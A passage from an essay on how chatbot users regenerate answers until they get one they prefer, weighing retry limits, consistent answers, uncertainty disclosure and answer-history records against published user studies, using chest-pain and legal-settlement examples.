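*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies a similar idea to law. Its LexGuard system uses a solver, a program that checks whether the facts of a case satisfy explicit legal conditions. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than existing legal AI systems. The conclusion should change with relevant facts, such as the signed release in the man's case, but not with irrelevant ones, such as his regret. Deciding whether what the insurer told him amounts to fraud is harder, and a model's judgment on that could still vary.

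### Limiting the button

Removing the regenerate button is the easiest change to make and to get around. In *The 'Regenerate' button has disappeared*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user explains that editing the last prompt and resubmitting it has the same effect with one extra click. According to a complaint in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, ChatGPT already prevents users from regenerating an earlier answer after sending another message.

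A cap on all identical requests would do more. If each draw has a 10% chance of producing the answer the user wants, limiting the user to three draws instead of ten cuts the chance of getting it from 65% to 27%. But the cap would inconvenience people with harmless reasons for retrying. One user's post, *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, describes combining the best parts of several attempts when revising academic work, coding or translating. The company could limit the cap to questions about emergencies and legal rights, if its software could recognize them reliably.

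### What a steady answer costs

There is a good case for consistency. Prabhune and colleagues point out that we would doubt a professional who answered the same question differently on different days. It is also unfair if, purely by chance, one person hears that a symptom is urgent and another with the same symptom doesn't.

A steady answer can still be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people with the same urgent symptoms ask the same question, and the model wrongly reassures 10% of the time. If it generated a separate answer for each person, it would mislead about 100 of them. If it gave everyone the same answer, it would mislead all of them or none. Even if the average error rate across many questions stayed the same, each mistake would affect far more people.

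Blocking retries also removes a way to catch mistakes. In the English medication reviews described earlier, a later run often found a problem after the first had found none. Some of those warnings were presumably right, and a system that kept repeating its first answer would never have shown them.

A fixed answer can also hide that a question was close. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people and several language models labeled the legal reasoning in court opinions and dissents. The less the people agreed on a question, the less certain the models were. Forcing one confident answer would discard that information. But variation isn't always informative, as the medical dilemmas discussed earlier showed.

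Some reasonable views may disappear even if people consult several chatbots. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules did not cover a point, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another, and both interpretations were defensible. On the disputed grades, 22 models came close to the two examiners' interpretation, and only one came close to the third's. According to the study, choosing a model for its agreement with a human panel will build in the majority's interpretation.

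An AI system may give the same conclusion every time but different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested models that checked whether other AI systems had followed instructions. The models' verdicts were more than 99% stable, but the evidence they cited for the same verdict often changed. If a company shows only one version of an answer, the user can't discover that the reasons vary.

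Medical advice also involves value judgments, and a widely used model can apply the same ones to every patient. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight models and doctors gave to four values when choosing between reasonable treatments. The doctors as a group gave about 44% of the weight to respect for the patient's wishes, but four of the twelve models, including GPT-5.2, gave it only 6% to 13%. The exact weights are uncertain because the rankings of values often changed when other physicians relabeled the cases.

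Patients can get a second opinion from a doctor with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues say patient-facing chatbots have no comparable safeguard. A company could show patients advice from several models, but whoever chose the models would also influence which values patients encountered.

### Should the answer to the man be "no" or "contested"?

Suppose a model tells the man with the settlement 70% of the time that he can't reopen his case, and 30% of the time that he may be able to. If he generates three answers, he has a 66% chance of getting at least one hopeful one. A company could instead have the chatbot always give the majority answer or always say that the question is contested.

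Stating the majority view as "he almost certainly can't reopen the case" is misleading. "Probably can't" would reflect the split better, but the 70% only measures how often the model reaches that conclusion. The chance that a court would refuse him could be much higher or lower.

Calling the question contested can also mislead. If courts consistently enforce releases like his, the disagreement exists only in the model's answers. The models in the study of split appeals often wavered on different cases, so one model's inconsistent answers are poor evidence that the law is unsettled.

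A more honest answer would give the likely outcome and what could change it. The chatbot could tell the man that he probably can't reopen the case because he signed a release, but that there may be an exception if the insurer lied about what he was signing. It could also give this answer every time. The man would then have a fact to investigate instead of a reason to regenerate the answer.

Including the exception in the first answer would probably also give the user less reason to try other chatbots. If he reads only "no", he still lacks the answer he wants, and a hopeful reply from another chatbot may persuade him that the first one was wrong. Finding the exception elsewhere adds little if he has already read it, though he could still quote it without the rest of the answer and so get what he wants without retrying. Nobody appears to have tested which kind of answer makes people stop asking.

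The company would also have to decide how much disagreement makes a question contested. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes asking three or four models from different families and using how much they agree to decide when to withhold an answer. If the company called a question contested over even slight disagreement, it would make many hopeless claims look arguable. The method also misses errors that all the models share.

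For the woman with chest pressure, a system that showed only the majority answer could be dangerous. If 70% of the model's answers told her to wait and 30% told her to see a doctor today, she would never see the warning. An unnecessary appointment does much less harm than an untreated heart attack, so a 30% minority may be reason enough to send her to a doctor.

### What users could still do

Even if identical requests always produced identical answers, a user who wanted a different answer could reword the question. *PSF-Med* (2026) gives an example in which a medical model, shown the same image both times, answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no when asked about "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung", which is the same condition.

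Opening a new account would get around a cap on retries, but it wouldn't change the answer if the computation were repeatable or if all accounts shared the same stored answers. Someone could still use a rival chatbot, which might give a different answer.

Blocking only exact repeats could make answer shopping worse by pushing users to reword their questions in more hopeful terms. If the woman finds that the button always returns the same warning, she may start calling her symptoms indigestion, giving the chatbot a less accurate description of her condition.

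## Can the discarded answers be made visible, and does that help?

A chatbot app could show users how much its answers vary, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would stop people from picking the answer they hoped for. In studies where readers had no reason to prefer one answer, conflicting answers sometimes made them more careful. A person who hopes to hear that a problem can wait might just pick that answer.

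### Is a single confident answer misleading?

Suppose that in seven draws out of ten, the model tells the woman with chest pressure to see a doctor today. That may be good advice, but she can't tell from one answer that the next could easily contradict it, and she will probably take it at face value. In the 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the UK*, 63% to 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on topics that included health and legal matters.

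*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes that an answer should sound only as certain as the model is consistent. Each claim gets two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is how likely the claim sounds to a reader from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict it. For an answer with one claim, faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|. If "you need a doctor today" has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.7, its faithfulness is 0.7. With the same confidence, "you probably need a doctor today" would have a faithfulness close to 1 if readers took "probably" to mean about 70%.

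Yona and colleagues tested five Google and OpenAI models on factual questions. Without special instructions, none of them hedged, even when their answers varied. When asked to express uncertainty, they hedged sometimes, but often in the wrong places. The best result was 0.70 on a version of the score that gives 0.5 to a model that always sounds certain. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

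Hedging the advice could also be dangerous, because the woman might use "probably" as an excuse to wait. An honest answer can admit that the cause is uncertain while still giving firm advice: "This may be harmless, but see a doctor today, because waiting could be fatal if it's your heart."

If she asks again and the conclusion changes, the app should tell her that the new answer contradicts the earlier one and that she gave no new information to explain the change. Otherwise she may assume the second answer corrects the first. Software could compare the conclusions and add this message automatically. For chest pressure, the message should also say that she still needs to see a doctor.

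### Would disclosure help or confuse people?

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't take contradictory answers into account if they don't know about them. Contradictions can also reveal mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations did so, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so something else about those answers may have contributed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people followed inconsistent answers less, especially after watching a video that presented language models as machines.

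The main argument against disclosure is that it may make people doubt good advice too. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes with more detailed information about its risks in an experiment with 500 US adults. The detailed information lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it. Some detailed versions also explained the causes of the risks, such as the role of probability in generating answers, but this had no clear additional effect.

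The woman might use a general warning that answers vary as a reason to ignore an answer she dislikes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that people may discount advice that conflicts with what they already believe about their symptoms. If she has decided she has indigestion, the warning could make her less safe.

Showing the discarded answers could also alarm people with nothing seriously wrong. Someone with a pulled muscle might see that one answer in ten recommended an ambulance and go to the emergency room unnecessarily. A person who compulsively seeks reassurance might keep asking until that one answer disappeared.

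### Four possible designs

These examples show how an app might present the variation to the woman with chest pressure.

| Design | What she would see |
|---|---|
| Answers side by side | Three answers in columns, two telling her to see a doctor today and one saying she can wait |
| Stated split | "Seven of ten answers advised urgent care. Three said it could wait." |
| Notice on regeneration | "Ten minutes ago, the advice was to see a doctor today. Has anything changed?" |
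| Full record | A file with every answer she received, in order, and the wording and time of each question |

Comparing answers in columns takes time, but software can help. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that merges the points on which several models agree and colors the differences. In a test with 18 people, using it was faster and took less mental effort than comparing and combining the answers by hand. The same display could highlight the difference when one model, asked repeatedly, answers "today" one time and "after the weekend" another. But the system also lets users build a new answer from the parts they choose, so someone shopping for an answer could keep the comforting sentences and leave out the warnings.

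Showing several answers also exposes more people to a rare bad one. If each answer has a 10% chance of advising the woman to wait, she has a 65% chance of seeing that advice when shown ten answers, even if she would never have pressed the regenerate button.

A stated split is quicker to read, but the woman might mistake "seven of ten" for her chance of needing urgent care. It is also only a rough estimate of how often the model would give that answer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Because a model can repeat the same mistake, even ten matching answers out of ten wouldn't prove the answer right.

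Users could also regenerate the whole set of answers until they got a split they liked, unless the app saved the first count. If the model recommends urgent care 70% of the time, about one in seven sets of ten answers will show an even split or a majority for waiting. The display should also include advice on what to do, whatever the split.

The app could show a notice when the woman tries to regenerate an answer, and let her choose "I have a new symptom", "I left something out", "I can't get to a doctor" or "I want to check the answer". If she can't get to a doctor, the app could tell her how to reach a nurse by phone or when to call an ambulance. If nothing has changed, it could keep the earlier warning above the new answer.

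The app could show her that warning without including it in the model's input, so the new answer would still be a separate draw.

The notice should also appear when the first answer was reassuring, and it shouldn't suggest that she has to justify asking again. She may be pressing the button because she doubts that it is safe to wait. The app should show the notice only for serious questions, because people would soon dismiss it without reading if it appeared every time they wanted another birthday poem.

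A full record would be most useful to someone other than the user. A doctor could see that the woman first described "pressure", later called it "indigestion" and then stopped mentioning her stent. The doctor might learn more from those changes than from the chatbot's advice. The man with the settlement could give his lawyer a list of the exceptions the chatbot had mentioned, along with the answers in which it said none applied. A short summary at the top would save the professional from reading ten similar answers. But as with the disclosure of auditor changes, the record helps only if someone reads it, and the woman may stay home without showing it to anyone.

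### What happened when people saw several answers

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, came closest to testing what a user sees after repeatedly regenerating an answer. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each person one question. Participants saw, in varying order, a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had put the same question to the model ten times.

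The researchers found no statistically significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed. They could easily have missed one, because so few people were spread across four questions.

In interviews, participants interpreted disagreement between answers in opposite ways. One participant saw contradictory answers to a logic puzzle and concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another asked who invented the lightbulb and took the different answers as a sign that the system was knowledgeable. Agreement could make people less careful. A participant who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said that if the main answer stayed the same, they wouldn't even check Google.

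An earlier and larger study, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), found clearer effects. It gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants who saw conflicting passages judged the AI less capable. They also did better on questions about the content, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages. This benefit was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

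Lee and colleagues also asked participants for their own answer before they read anything. Among those who disagreed with the AI, 54 of 57 switched to its answer when they saw only one passage or when all their passages agreed. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

Disagreement therefore made people less likely to follow the AI, but it didn't help them tell when the AI was wrong. They adopted the majority answer 71% of the time when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. The groups were small, but the result suggests that showing the woman a minority answer could weaken a correct warning as much as a mistaken one.

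The number of answers may also matter. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right 70% of the time. People predicted more accurately with a small panel than with one adviser, but larger panels brought no further improvement. Strong agreement led people to rely on the advice too much, a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were different models, so three answers from one chatbot might help less.

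### Showing uncertainty instead of extra answers

An app could also show one answer with an estimate of its uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. The AI answered four of them correctly. One group saw no estimate of uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or colors marking the words the model had generated with less certainty.

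None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from about 62% to 66%. Coloring individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step led people to check less for themselves, with web searches falling from 34% of questions to 25%. Both the step scores and the single score made people less confident in their own answers.

These estimates came from the model's word probabilities or from asking it how uncertain it was, so they didn't show how often its conclusion would change. A chatbot might assign a high probability to every word in "you can wait" once an early word has sent the answer in that direction. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that more information about uncertainty makes people more cautious.

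Giving arguments for both sides may work better. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) reports that people relied less on wrong explanations when the AI explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. But explaining both sides didn't help them significantly more than a search engine.

People may trust an AI less without acting differently. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written drafts about scientific papers. One version of the tool linked each claim to its evidence and marked unsupported claims, while the other gave ordinary source citations. The more detailed version lowered average trust from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the AI's text with either version. They may have wanted to avoid the effort of checking and rewriting. Similarly,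 the woman could doubt the advice to wait but follow it anyway, because seeing a doctor would cost her a day's pay.

### When someone wants a particular answer

Participants in these studies mostly had nothing to gain from one answer over another. For example, it made no difference to them whether Britain or Germany had more Nobel laureates. The researchers also chose how many answers each person saw, so they couldn't measure whether seeing more answers made people stop asking.

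Some participants' comments suggest how an answer shopper might react. In Lee and colleagues' study, one person who saw two conflicting answers took the one matching their original guess as a sign that the guess could be right. In Swoopes and colleagues' study, a participant who had asked about work-life balance trusted the system more when it gave several answers, explaining, "I can always find some information that I really approve of."

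Picking the answer one prefers does little harm when the choice is between exercise and fewer meetings. But if a woman does the same with advice about chest pressure, a display of ten answers could let her find the reassuring one immediately, when she might otherwise have given up after three warnings. She may also take it more seriously because the app presents it as one of several reasonable opinions.

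People don't always look for agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which of three AI advisers to consult about a dilemma. They chose one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision in 40% of cases, one that agreed on both in 31%, and one that agreed only on the decision in 29%. But people willing to hear another view may not follow it, and people may be less open-minded when they are frightened.

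Displaying all the answers together could also help someone shopping for an answer they like. A person who reads nine warnings one at a time can dismiss each before seeing the next, but may find them harder to ignore when they appear beside a single reassuring answer.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test these possibilities by giving people a harmless reason to want one answer, as the factory experiment described earlier did. Participants could judge whether fictional patients need urgent care. All of them would earn money for correct judgments, and half would also receive a bonus whenever the patient could safely wait. The bonus would depend only on the patient's actual condition, so participants couldn't earn it by judging that the patient could wait.

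Participants would consult a chatbot that drew from a fixed collection of real answers, so the researchers would know how often each conclusion appeared. Some participants would get an ordinary regenerate button, and the others would get one of the four designs. In the full-record design, participants would have to give their complete history to someone else before making a final judgment.

The researchers would also need to separate disagreement from accuracy, since models often give more varied answers to questions they get wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice on used-car prices, did this by making the AI right 75% of the time both when its signals agreed and when they conflicted. Any difference in how people responded would therefore come from the disagreement.

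The most important result would be how many urgent cases people missed. The researchers should count unnecessary appointments separately, because a design that sent everyone to a doctor would miss no urgent cases. They should also record how often people asked again and whether they stopped at the first answer they liked. If showing answers side by side helped people without the bonus but made those with it miss more urgent cases, the display would be helping people who wanted a particular answer to find it.

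Detecting a fall in missed cases from 30% to 20% would take about 290 people per group if each person judged one urgent case. Five designs (including the ordinary button) and two payment schemes would make ten groups, or about 2,900 people. Testing whether a design affected the two payment groups differently would take even more people, though having each person judge several cases would reduce the number.

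A small bonus does little to reproduce the fear of a heart attack or regret over a settlement. A chatbot company could follow up by showing the notice to a random half of consenting users who retry serious health questions, then asking both groups a few days later whether they had sought care. The other half would still need the usual emergency warnings.

### Who should keep the record?

A record of discarded answers can be more sensitive than the answer a user keeps. The woman's record would show what she feared, what she hoped to hear and how many times she asked. The man's would show he had read warnings against reopening his case, and his opponent might be able to obtain that record in a lawsuit.

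Such records could also grow quickly. LLMartini reports a one-week test in which 19 people used an earlier prototype with a regenerate button. The test stored every request and answer, which came to 1,893 questions and 8,058 answers after failed requests were removed, or about four answers per question.

Privacy protections can conflict with the notice. To remind the woman of yesterday's warning in a new chat, the app has to remember a health problem, which Claude doesn't do by default. As a compromise, the app could store a short note on her phone with the topic, date and advice, then delete it after a week. The company wouldn't need to keep her full description of her symptoms, but anyone who could unlock her phone might read the note.

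She should also control whether anyone else sees the full record. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not a consumer app that a patient uses on her own. If she gives the record to her doctor, it may become part of her medical file, so she should be able to share only a summary.

But if users can delete answers, they can also remove the warnings before sharing the record. The friend in the Hacker News story similarly deleted conversations that advised caution. An app could mark every exported record as possibly incomplete, which would protect the user's privacy but leave the doctor unsure what was missing. It could instead show how many answers the user had deleted, without revealing their contents.

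To report how the ten hidden answers split, the company could keep only the count and delete the answers. It would then hold less sensitive information, but neither the woman nor her doctor could check whether the software had counted correctly.
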